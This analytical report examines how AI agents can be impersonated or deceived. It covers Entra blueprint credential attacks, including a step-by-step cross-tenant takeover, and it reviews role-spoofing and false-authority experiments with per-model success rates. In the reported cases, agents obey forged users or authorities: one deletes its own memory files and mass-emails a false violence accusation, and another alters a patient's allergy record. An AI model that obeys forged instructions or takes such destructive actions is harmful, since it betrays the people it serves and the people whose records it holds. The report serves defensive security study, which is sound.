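An attacker with enough control over a blueprint can add a new credential to it instead of stealing an existing one. To find out who has that control, a researcher at Compass Security, a firm that tests companies' defences, ran about 460 tests of different roles, permissions and actions, and 60 succeeded.

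A blueprint's owner, an Agent ID Administrator and an AI Administrator could each carry out every tested action on the blueprint, including adding a credential. Some permissions that companies grant to software also allowed this. Two roles that manage ordinary applications gave no control over agents. An agent's sponsor, the employee Entra lists as responsible for it, could add more sponsors but had no other control over the agent.

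Blueprint owners are the most worrying of these users, because an owner may be an ordinary employee with no other special access. In Compass's demonstration, the researcher started with control of an owner's account, added a secret to the blueprint, and used it to sign in as one of the blueprint's agents. That agent had permission to assign roles, so the researcher used it to give the owner the Global Administrator role, which has full control of a tenant.

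At the insurer, the blueprint's owner might be the developer who built the claims agent and has since moved to another team. An attacker who took over the developer's account could act as the claims agent and read claim histories, even if the developer was never allowed to see them.

Proof of possession would not stop this attack, because the attacker holds the credential they added. The insurer would have to control who may add credentials.

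### From one tenant to a subsidiary's

In June 2026, Datadog demonstrated a similar attack across tenants. In the scenario, a parent company created a blueprint called "People Team Agents" in its own tenant, and a subsidiary used it to create an agent that helped employees locked out of their accounts. The two tenants needed no special connection, and an administrator at the subsidiary only had to approve the blueprint.

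The attacker started with the account of an Agent ID Administrator at the parent company and no access to the subsidiary. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker added a credential to the blueprint, but found that it had no agents in the parent company's tenant.
2. A guest account in the parent company's directory revealed the subsidiary's web domain, which led the attacker to its tenant.
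3. The new credential also worked in the subsidiary's tenant, where the attacker found the help agent and signed in as it.
4. The help agent could issue temporary passes, which let employees log in without their password or second factor. The attacker issued one for a Global Administrator's account and used it to take full control of the subsidiary's tenant.

The subsidiary had trusted whoever controlled the blueprint in the parent company's tenant, and its own administrators could not stop that person from adding a credential. According to Datadog, a company that gives an outside agent a permission is trusting the agent's developer with it.

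Datadog does not present this as a bug for Microsoft to fix, because the blueprint's credential worked as designed. Datadog also does not report any real attack of this kind.

The scenario also depended on choices that favoured the attacker. The parent company had lost control of a powerful administrator's account, and the subsidiary had allowed an outside blueprint's agent to issue passes for any account, including its most senior administrators' accounts. If the help agent had only been able to look up employees' names, the attacker would still have impersonated it but could not have taken over the tenant.

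### Which permissions Microsoft blocks

Microsoft withholds certain powers from agents, which limits the damage an impostor can do. For example, a company cannot make an agent a Global Administrator. Red Canary, a security company, says that most of the dangerous permissions are unavailable to agents.

Compass tested these limits by trying to give an agent 1,041 different permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. A company may have good reasons to grant many of the allowed permissions, but Compass rates six of them as dangerous enough to threaten the whole tenant. One of the six lets an agent add credentials to other applications, even though Microsoft blocks a broader permission that would allow the same thing.

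Red Canary and Compass could both be right, because Microsoft can block most of the dangerous permissions and still miss six. They also looked at different setups. Red Canary described an agent acting for a signed-in employee, which can do only what both the agent and the employee are allowed to do. In the attacks by Compass and Datadog, the agent used its own permissions, so no employee's limits applied.

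Datadog's demonstration also shows a weakness in blocking particular roles. The help agent was not a Global Administrator, but it had a permission that Microsoft allows, which the attacker used to log in as one.

An attacker who only wants confidential records may not need full control. Companies can still give an agent the Exchange Administrator role, which controls the company's email system, or the Global Reader role, which can view settings across the tenant. Compass also found no limits on the roles an agent can have in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. If the insurer kept its claim histories in Azure and gave an agent a powerful role there, an attacker impersonating that agent might reach them without becoming a directory administrator.

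Compass spent about two weeks on the research and warns that Microsoft is still changing the product. Compass also did not consider Conditional Access, the Entra feature that lets a company refuse sign-ins that break its rules. A company that used it well might have blocked some of these attacks. According to Bertram, however, using it for agents requires Microsoft's Agent 365 licence, bought separately or as part of a larger package, so not every customer has it.

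### BluePhishing: approving an outsider's blueprint

The Compass and Datadog attacks on existing blueprints both began with a compromised account inside a company. *BluePhishing* (7 November 2026), a report by the email security company Proofpoint, describes a method that starts from outside. The attacker creates a blueprint in their own tenant and persuades someone at the target company to approve it.

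Antipov (2026) explains Proofpoint's method in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, a Russian-language news report. The attacker sends the victim a link to Microsoft's genuine approval page. If an administrator approves, the blueprint can receive access across the whole organisation. An ordinary employee can approve only the access they already have.

Once someone approves, Entra adds a blueprint principal to the company's tenant and automatically gives it the right to create agent identities. The attacker also needs the tenant's identifier and the details of an employee to name as the new agent's sponsor. Proofpoint says an outsider can find these without breaking in. The attacker then signs in with the blueprint's secret, creates an agent inside the victim's tenant and receives a token for it.

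The new agent inherits the permissions that the victim approved for the blueprint. In Proofpoint's experiment, those permissions gave it access to information about the company's users and groups. Proofpoint did not demonstrate stealing customer records, but an attacker could request broader permissions, which the victim would have to approve.

At the insurer, an attacker might name the blueprint "Repair Estimate Assistant" and send the link to an administrator expecting software from a repair firm. As with a false registration, Entra would then issue a genuine identity to a party that nobody had verified.

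Antipov's headline refers to 250 agents because one approval lets the attacker create that many. They would all inherit the same permissions, so the extra agents would not let the attacker read anything more unless someone at the company gave them further access. They might still make the attack harder to clean up.

A company can manage the access it originally approved, but it cannot revoke the blueprint principal's right to create agents. Bertram, citing Microsoft's documentation, says the only way to end the attacker's access is to disable or remove the blueprint principal itself.

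Antipov reported on 11 November 2026 that Proofpoint had tested BluePhishing only in an experiment and that there was no evidence of real attacks. Fadilpašić's (2026) headline, *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access*, suggests that criminals were already using the method, while eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) describes researchers demonstrating it.

Compass had demonstrated essentially the same attack months before Proofpoint, using a malicious blueprint called "SuperFreeAI". Its result was more serious because the administrator in its test approved a more powerful permission, which let the new agent add credentials to the company's existing applications. The attacker could then impersonate those applications as well.

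Proofpoint told Microsoft about BluePhishing before publishing. Antipov does not mention a fix, but says attackers could have more opportunities from November 2026, when Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default. Redmond (2026) explains in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* that administrators will have a setting to control this.

The planned change would make little difference to BluePhishing, because the attacker creates the malicious blueprint in a tenant they already control. It would matter more for the attack on blueprint owners that Compass demonstrated. If more employees create blueprints, and so become their owners, an attacker has more accounts to target.

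To prevent BluePhishing, Proofpoint advises companies to restrict who may approve outside blueprints and to check the permissions each one requests. A blueprint can be malicious even when the Microsoft approval page is genuine.

### Similar attacks on ordinary applications

None of the Entra demonstrations involved a known criminal attack, but attackers have used similar methods against ordinary applications. Proofpoint says Microsoft's system for agents "closely mirrors the traditional application model" and inherits many of its weaknesses.

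Datadog compares its demonstration to an intrusion by Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state-backed hacking group. The group compromised an application in one tenant and used it to gain powerful access in another. The attacker in Datadog's demonstration did the same with a blueprint. Attackers have therefore already exploited this kind of trust between tenants, although the Midnight Blizzard intrusion did not involve AI agents.

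BluePhishing also has an older equivalent, consent phishing, in which an attacker persuades someone to approve a malicious application. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) describes real attacks of this kind since late 2025. The attackers posed as officials, journalists or event organisers and sent links to prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. The FBI warns that once a victim approves the application, the attacker can read and send the victim's email without knowing the password.

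These attacks show that people approve malicious requests, but the targets were personal accounts. An administrator at an insurer may be more careful than someone who thinks they are opening a party invitation, and the company may restrict which applications its staff can approve. The FBI's warning therefore makes BluePhishing more plausible, but doesn't show how often it would succeed against a company.

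Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that criminals already search for exposed application secrets and use them to enter companies' systems. A blueprint's secret would be a natural target too, and could be more useful to them than an ordinary application's because it works for every agent made from the blueprint.

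## Experiments on whether agents believe a false identity

The attacks on ServiceNow and Entra all worked because a system accepted a secret, a credential or an approval it should not have trusted. An impostor without any of these can still use the claims agent's name in a message. Unless ordinary code checks who sent the message, the language model has to decide from the text whether to trust the sender.

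Several research groups have tested how well models make that decision. In most of their experiments, the impostor pretends to be a person, such as the agent's user, its owner or a senior official. Only a few test false information about an agent, the case that matters most for the insurer's records agent.

### Text that poses as the user

A language model receives a conversation as one stream of text containing the user's requests, the model's own replies and whatever its tools return, such as an email or a web page. The software around the model inserts reserved markers to show where each message starts and ends, and labels each message with a role such as "user" or "tool". Developers train models to follow the user's instructions over any that appear in a tool's output. If an attacker gets instructions into that output, for instance by sending an email, the model is therefore more likely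 to follow them if it mistakes them for a message from the user.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack role spoofing. The attacker cannot insert a genuine marker, because the software converts any imitation into ordinary text. The researchers instead wrote text that resembled the markers and also read like a user's request.

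One test had 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating controls. In each task, the agent had to read one tool result and then take one action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar. The attacker used text in the tool result to request a different task from the same set. The attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the attacker's task.

The attack succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Its success rate was 98.8 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 98.5 percent against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.5 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without an attack, every model made the correct tool call more than 95 percent of the time, so general unreliability does not explain these results.

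Most of the attacker's tasks were harmless, because the researchers wanted to test whether the model misjudged the sender, not whether it would agree to do damage. For harmful requests, they used AgentDojo, an established test environment for attacks on agents. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. They compared how often the model carried out the attacker's task when the real user requested it and when the request appeared in forged text.

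| Model | Complied with the forged text | Complied with the real user | Forged rate as a share of real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the forged requests. Its figure in the last column is still about 100 percent because it was just as reluctant when the real user asked, and the excess over 100 percent is within the margin of error. Its refusals seem to have depended on what the request was, not on who sent it. This is a problem for the insurer. A request for a claim history is an ordinary part of the claims agent's work, so a model that would refuse to wire money to a stranger has no similar reason to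 refuse a forged request for a file.

The attacker in these tests could insert any characters, which many real tools do not allow. AgentDojo's default format alters some characters before the model sees them. With that format, the researchers could not make the attack work on Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.4 complied with the forged text 86.6 percent as often as with the real user. They then tried another common format and also neutralised line breaks and quotation marks. The attack worked on both models, which complied with the forged text about 83 percent as often as with the real user. An insurer could make role spoofing harder by cleaning up what its tools return, but it would be unwise to rely on that alone.

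### Why models misjudge who is speaking

A model could identify the sender by finding the last genuine marker and reading the role that follows it. Edelman and colleagues proved that even a tiny two-layer model can apply this simple rule. They think large models fail to learn it because other rules work equally well on ordinary training data.

One of these rules relies on content: a model can guess the sender from the style of the text, because short instructions usually come from users and structured data usually comes from tools. Another relies on structure but counts anything that looks like a marker as one. In normal conversations, both give the same answer as the correct rule.

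In the proof, the tiny model has a setting, η, from 0 to 1, that controls how much weight it gives an imitation marker. At η = 0 the model ignores these markers and always identifies the true sender, while at η = 1 it treats them as genuine and an attacker can fool it. If the training conversations contain no imitation markers, the model's output is the same for every value of η, so training cannot push η towards 0. The proof shows that a model could go wrong in this way, but it doesn't establish that commercial models did.

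To see which cues real models use, the researchers showed them a conversation and asked whether a particular message had come from a tool. Some conversations had misleading wording but no imitation markers. Others used random web text in the messages, so only the imitation markers could mislead. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by wording but failed on the markers, whereas GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by wording. The results changed with the phrasing of the question, so they are a poor basis for ranking models.

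Training a model against one cue did little for the other. Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download and modify, initially failed on both. The researchers trained one copy on misleading wording and another on imitation markers, then tested them with attacks they had not seen:

| Attack | Original model | Trained on misleading wording | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading wording | 0% correct | 100% correct | 0% correct |
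| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% correct | 0% correct | 100% correct |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% correct | 36.2% correct | 100% correct |

The effect was worse in a much smaller model that the researchers trained from scratch. It ignored imitation markers until it learned to resist misleading wording, and then it began to follow them. This might explain why recent models withstand many older attacks but still fail against this one. Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may fix this weakness by training on such examples, but they doubt that the model will then have learned the correct rule.

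### Detecting the mistake inside the model

The software that runs an agent can always identify the source of each message. If it could also detect which source the model attributes a message to, it could compare the two and raise an alarm when they differ.

The researchers first tried asking the model. They tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B on 1,000 conversations of each kind, and the answers exposed every attack with no false alarms. When the researchers added a sentence to the attacker's text telling the model to attribute everything to a tool, Gemma's answers exposed none of the attacks and Qwen's exposed a quarter.

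A linear probe worked much better. This simple classifier reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text and estimates, for each fragment, whether the model is treating it as a tool's output. The researchers trained the probe without examples of attacks, using conversations filled with random fragments of text so that style could not reveal the sender.

The probe caught every attack in the same test, including those with the added sentence. In a broader test with seven kinds of forged text, it could catch more than 99 percent of the attacks that had fooled the model, with no false alarms. That test included about 2,150 clean samples, which is too few to rule out a rate of one false alarm per thousand messages. An insurer whose agents open 50,000 documents a day might still get 50 false alarms a day.

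The probe only detects an attack, so other software must stop the agent. It also needs access to the model's internal computations, so an insurer that rents a closed model would have to depend on the provider to run the probe.

More importantly for agent impersonation, the probe only distinguishes a tool's output from other text. If the insurer's software delivers messages from other agents as tool output, the probe would show no mismatch when the repair firm's agent poses as the claims agent, because the message is still tool output.

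### False claims of authority

An impostor can also just claim authority. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested this on groups of four agents working in education, law, finance, health care or news. Its impersonation attack added a false claim of authority to a harmful request, for example that an administrator had asked for it. Each field had ten such requests, so each model faced 50 in every arrangement of agents. An attack succeeded if the agents used the simulated tool that the harmful request called for.

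The researchers used two frameworks for building groups of agents, AutoGen and CrewAI. In some arrangements, a lead agent planned and delegated the work. In others, the agents took fixed turns, or each agent chose which one went next. The table gives the success rate of the impersonation attack for four of the ten models, and the average for the seven models tested in every arrangement.

| Model | AutoGen, lead agent | AutoGen, fixed turns | AutoGen, agents choose | CrewAI, lead agent | CrewAI, fixed turns |
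|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 88% | 92% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 98% | 94% | 74% | 54% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80% | 88% | 92% | 80% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 94% | 92% | 6% | 24% |
| Average of seven | 81% | 91% | 89% | 67% | about 61% |

In AutoGen, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate with a lead agent (44 percent) and with fixed turns (40 percent), and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest when the agents chose who went next (52 percent). All ten models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the models a company would buy today.

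The effect of the framework may be more lasting. Kavathekar and colleagues suggest that CrewAI is safer because it assigns tasks to agents in advance. But much of the gap between the two lead-agent arrangements comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which complied with nearly all the false authorities in AutoGen and refused most of them in CrewAI. Without Llama, the averages are 80 percent for AutoGen and 77 percent for CrewAI.

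Kavathekar and colleagues' results cast doubt on their conclusion that impersonation works largely because agents give priority to people who appear to have authority. They also tested a command that claimed no authority and simply told agents to ignore earlier instructions. In AutoGen's lead-agent arrangement, this command succeeded about 81 percent of the time across all ten models, compared with 78 percent for impersonation. Impersonation did clearly better only when the agents chose who went next, with 82 percent against 68 percent. Many of the agents might have complied whoever had asked. To isolate the effect of the false name, researchers would have to send the same harmful request with and without it.

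One of the health-care cases closely resembles the insurer's situation. A message supposedly from "Dr. Smith from the compliance board" asked a group of agents to remove an allergic reaction from a patient's diagnostic report. The lead agent, which ran on Qwen3-32B in CrewAI, delegated the request, and a second agent reported that it had altered the records. Neither checked who Dr. Smith was, and they could hardly have done so, because the test gave the agents only their job descriptions, their tools and the request. A real hospital would at least know whose account had sent the message.

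### Requests from a genuine peer

In July 2025, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, reported that models which refused a malicious command from a person would obey it when another agent passed it on. They later revised the paper, and the figures changed a great deal:

| How the command reached the model | First version, 17 models | Later version, 18 models |
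|---|---|---|
| Directly, in a prompt | 41.2% vulnerable | 94.4% vulnerable |
| Hidden in a document | 52.9% vulnerable | 83.3% vulnerable |
| From another agent | 82.4% vulnerable | 100% vulnerable |

The later version explains that the researchers tried six wordings of each attack up to three times, and classed a model as vulnerable if it ran the malicious program even once. The 100 percent is therefore the share of models that ran the program at least once in up to 18 attempts, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

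The revision also weakens the original claim. In the first version, at least seven models resisted the direct command and then obeyed another agent. In the later version, only Llama 4 did so. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the command in the document but had already obeyed the direct one. Because so few models resisted any command, the later experiment provides little evidence about whether models trust agents more than people.

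In the test, one agent answered questions from a collection of documents and a second could run commands on a computer. The attacker hid an instruction in a document that led the first agent to ask the second to run a malicious program, and the second complied. Both agents were genuine, so the attacker took over the first agent rather than impersonating it.

Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the result to implicit trust between agents, but the second agent's setup may be a simpler explanation. Its only job was to carry out what the first agent asked, its instructions included little about security, and it never saw the suspicious document. An agent with the same job might have complied just as readily if a person had sent the command.

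The insurer's records agent has a similar job, answering requests from agents such as the claims agent. If a claimant's document tricks the claims agent into requesting a neighbour's history, the insurer should not expect the records agent's model to detect the problem.

### False labels on agents

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, came closer to testing a false agent identity. In their experiment, a lead agent could consult four helper agents, one of which had a risky goal. The lead agent saw each helper's label, which could give the helper's model, its quality tier or whether it belonged to the lead agent's model family. The researchers could make these labels false.

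The researchers created 1,890 tasks, including some with malicious add-ons or web pages that contained hidden instructions. Eight models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3, served as the lead agent. The researchers ran the models in three agent programs, which produced 27,826 valid runs.

In one of those programs, OpenCode, a lead agent that saw truthful family labels obtained the risky helper's answer in 25.9 percent of tasks. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that outsiders appeared to be family and vice versa, the figure rose to 74.6 percent. The reversal apparently had less effect on whether the lead agent acted on the risky answer, which determined the action taken in 18.1 percent of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3 percent with reversed ones.

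The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the models behind the helpers also changed in the paper's worked examples. Some models may be easier to mislead than others.

When another helper contradicted the risky answer, the lead agent still acted on the risky answer in 72 percent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48 to 100 percent across the 16 combinations of model and program.

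Mao and colleagues also tried to reduce the influence of labels, using MiniMax-M3 as the lead agent. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although the score for actual harm, where higher is worse, rose slightly in two of the three programs. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three, including from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode.

The insurer should still authenticate agents. The helper with the proven label was what it claimed to be, but it was still pursuing a risky goal. A language model may wrongly take proof of identity as a reason to trust what the agent says. The insurer can avoid this by using the credential in the code that controls access and not presenting it to the model as a recommendation.

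The labels in this experiment described a brand or type of model. None identified a particular agent with a right to see particular records, as the name "claims agent" does. The lead agent also chose whom to ask for help, whereas the records agent has to decide whom to answer.

### False names in a live deployment

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) left six agents running for two weeks, whereas controlled tests usually give a model one short task. The agents had their own email accounts, files and access to Discord, a chat service. Twenty researchers talked to them and tried to make them misbehave.

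One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the name and followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings. The researcher was also able to rename Ash and reassign administrative access to it.

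After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same trick to report a false emergency. Posing as Chris, the researcher accused a named person of planning violence and told Ash to spread the warning. Ash emailed it to its whole contact list, and within minutes recipients were asking what was going on.

These are single episodes, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. Some other attacks in the study failed, including a request for help forging an email. The agents also had unusual freedom, since they could run any command on their own machines and rewrite their own instructions.

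In the display-name episode, Discord supplied a reliable ID with every message, and Ash had used it correctly in the first channel, but nothing made it do so in the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but still leave the comparison to the model. For the insurer's records agent, the equivalent ID is the name in the caller's token, which ordinary code can check in every conversation.

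### Altered messages between agents

An attacker who can change messages between two agents can rewrite a genuine question from the claims agent before it reaches the records agent, which then attributes the new wording to the claims agent. This attack comes closer than any other in these experiments to forging a message from a particular agent.

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) describes an attack called "Agent-in-the-Middle", in which the attacker intercepts and changes one chosen agent's messages without altering the agents themselves. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) extends this attack by spreading the changes over several rounds of conversation to make them harder to notice.

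An attack of this kind can succeed without exposing any records. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) reproduced Agent-in-the-Middle with an attacker that tried to make the agents refuse their work, and measured success as the share of requests they refused. At the insurer, such refusals would delay claims without revealing anyone's medical history, so a high success rate in this test does not measure the risk to confidential data.

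The attacker also needs a position between the agents. Encrypted connections keep out someone listening on the network, but not an intermediary that decrypts each message and re-encrypts it before passing it on, as some company gateways do. *MIRROR* (2026), which proposes a defence against such intermediaries, says that a signature from the sending agent would expose any change to a message. It adds that companies would then have to issue, store and replace a private key for every agent, which is a burden when many organisations are involved.

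The review *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that systems of agents often infer identity from the conversation and from descriptions of each agent's role. This fairly describes the systems in most of these experiments, but it would not describe an insurer that follows A2A, which requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request.

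### How access controls would change the results

In most of these experiments, convincing the model was enough for the attack to succeed, because the agent already had a tool that would carry out the request. The insurer would normally have code between the model's decision and the records, and that code would stop some attacks much more reliably than others.

Simply claiming to be Chris, Dr. Smith or the claims agent should fail if code takes the caller's identity from the token and decides on access before the model sees the message. Role spoofing would still work. If a document leads the claims agent to believe that a claims handler has asked for another policyholder's file, the agent sends the request itself, with its own valid token. As with other confused deputy attacks, only a rule that limits the claims agent to files connected with the current claim would block the request. Role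 spoofing could therefore be more dangerous to a well-run insurer than a message that forges an agent's identity.

A direct test of agent impersonation would give an agent a valid credential in its own name and have it claim another agent's name in its message. The receiving agent would hold records that only that other agent may see. Researchers could send each request with and without the false name and count how often the receiving agent released the records. If they repeated the test with code deciding access, they could measure how much of the risk comes from leaving that decision to the model.

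## Recorded intrusions that used software identities

In the largest recorded intrusions that used software identities, the attackers gained access by presenting a credential that belonged to a trusted product, without having to mislead a language model.

In McKinsey's claims-agent scenario, an impostor uses an AI agent's identity to take confidential records out of a company. The closest recorded case is a 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot. In the more recent intrusions with an attack tool called ARTEX, the impostors were AI agents, but they mostly used the identities of ordinary applications.

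### Salesloft Drift: tokens from an AI chatbot

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many customers connect Drift to Salesforce, a service where companies keep records of their own customers. The connection uses OAuth, so Drift holds a token that gives it access to each connected customer's Salesforce records, much as the insurer's claims agent holds one for claim histories.

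Salesloft confirmed that attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Each customer had approved its own connection, but these separate approvals gave little protection. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft led the attackers to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

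The main account of the thefts, Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates them from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers, whom Google tracks as UNC6395, presented the stolen tokens, so Salesforce treated their requests as Drift's. The attackers exported large volumes of data about customer accounts, possible sales, users and support cases. One query requested users' names, job titles, email addresses and phone numbers.

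The attackers mainly wanted more credentials. After taking the records, they searched them for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores company data. People often include credentials in support requests. If the insurer had been a Drift customer, the attackers could have found in its sales records a password that a claims handler once sent to a support desk, and used it to reach claim files.

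Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which is not a count of confirmed thefts. The attackers could reach so many organisations because they used a program to automate the theft.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. In an alert that day, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen their tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google warned of the thefts six days later. On 28 August, it added that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

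The basic facts are well established. Google published its findings with technical evidence that customers could check against their own logs, and it was not a Drift customer. By 28 August, Salesloft had hired Google's subsidiary Mandiant to help investigate, so Google had a client's interests to consider in anything it published later.

Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform. The attackers used valid tokens that belonged to someone else, and Salesforce accepted them. Proof of possession could have stopped this only if Salesloft had kept the secret keys out of the attackers' reach. Narrower permissions would probably have helped too. One of the attackers' queries requested up to 10,000 support cases. A website chatbot may need to look up a customer, but it is hard to see why it would need thousands of cases at once.

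How well the case matches the claims-agent scenario depends on whether Drift counts as an AI agent. The Hacker News calls it an "AI chat agent", and it had standing access to confidential records. But the attackers used its connection to Salesforce and did not need its language model, so the same theft would have worked against a chatbot that gave fixed answers. The case is therefore strong evidence that attackers steal and use the kind of token an agent holds, but it provides little evidence about dangers specific to agents.

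### ARTEX: AI agents on the attackers' side

ARTEX is a free program whose AI agents run penetration tests, the simulated attacks that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents choose and carry out most of the steps. ARTEX works with language models from several companies and has none of its own.

According to the FBI notice *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026), a developer released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised tests, and criminals and other attackers were misusing it by August. The developer took it down on 8 October, but copies still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, so the number is a poor measure of criminal use.

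Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (25 November 2026) names six groups that have abused the program. They include a Chinese group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon and a North Korean group it calls Onyx Sleet. Microsoft says they used the program to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks, attacking credentials and exploiting flaws in web applications.

Some intrusions that use AI agents do not involve impersonation. According to the FBI, attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike reported that the attackers used it to find vulnerabilities and compromise particular services. These are ordinary intrusion methods, carried out faster. *The Trust Cascade*, a report from the security company CYFIRMA, classifies such cases as "agent-enabled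 conventional intrusion", separate from those in which someone steals a credential or abuses access that a company has already granted.

The FBI's list of techniques includes literal forgery, which is rare in this field. Attackers using ARTEX forged an administrator's token with authentication keys that the victim had not replaced. They also exploited systems that accepted unsigned statements of a user's identity. Both techniques defeat the first of the insurer's four checks, which is whether the credential is valid. An attacker with the authorization server's signing key could also issue tokens in the claims agent's name, and the records agent could not tell them from real ones. The FBI names no victim for either technique, and the forged token belonged to an administrator rather than an agent.

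### ConnectWise: one application, thousands of customers

In October 2026, attackers took over the identity of ConnectWise's Cloud Backup application and used it to enter customers' Microsoft 365 tenants. Cloud Backup, formerly SkyKick, copies customers' data from those tenants. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computer systems.

A backup application's identity is very useful to an attacker. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) explains that Cloud Backup has to read mailboxes, files, Teams data and directory data to copy them, and write to them to restore them. Anyone with its credential has the same access in every tenant that approved the application, without needing a second factor.

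Huntress, a company that monitors customers' systems for intrusions, reconstructed the first days. On 13 and 14 October, someone tried and failed to guess passwords at four law firms. Early on 15 October, requests for tokens in Cloud Backup's name began coming from the same internet address. The requests moved from tenant to tenant every few seconds, which suggested a script working through a list. By the evening of 16 October, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 tenants.

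The application had proved its identity with a client assertion, a signed statement presented when requesting a token. Signing one normally requires a secret key, so the attackers either had ConnectWise's key or had added one of their own. Proof of possession does not protect against an attacker who holds such a key.

The key belonged to ConnectWise's own tenant, and IntelFusions stresses that no customer action could have produced it. Datadog's demonstration with a parent company and its subsidiary relied on the same kind of trust. If the insurer had used Cloud Backup, the attackers could have read claims handlers' mailboxes without touching any account the insurer controlled, however carefully it had limited the claims agent.

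*AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (Microsoft, 2026), published on 21 October, attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data. Coker (2026) summarises the report in *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants*. The group had targeted hundreds of organisations since September and often gained privileged access in less than three hours. It usually starts by guessing passwords or exploiting internet-facing software, then adds its own credentials to existing applications so that it can return.

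Published accounts disagree about how many tenants the attackers entered:

| Source | Tenants | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Huntress, 16 October | 162 | Confirmed unauthorised sign-ins |
| Microsoft, as Coker reports it | More than 2,250 | Attempted sign-ins |
| FBI, 13 November | More than 2,250 | Tenants to which the compromise "enabled access" |

The FBI's wording is stronger than Microsoft's, but is probably not based on a separate count. The FBI's notice gives the same reference for this figure and for the claim about three hours, and both match Microsoft's report. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* also describes attempted sign-ins. The true number of tenants entered is at least 162 and perhaps much higher, because Huntress counted early and could see only part of the attack.

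Coker reports that Microsoft found further activity in multiple customers' tenants after the attackers signed in. The attackers explored the tenants, changed applications' credentials to keep their access, and altered accounts, groups and privileged roles. These changes are serious, but they do not establish that the attackers took confidential records. ConnectWise said it had no indication that anyone had compromised its customers' existing backup archives, which it keeps encrypted and isolated. But the attackers could have read the live mailboxes and files, so this is only partly reassuring.

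ConnectWise discovered the unauthorised access to its application identities on 17 October and suspended the service, which customers relied on to recover data. The service was back in operation on 28 October, according to Kovar (2026) in *ConnectWise CTO*. Customers went without it for those 11 days because ConnectWise could not safely let its own application sign in.

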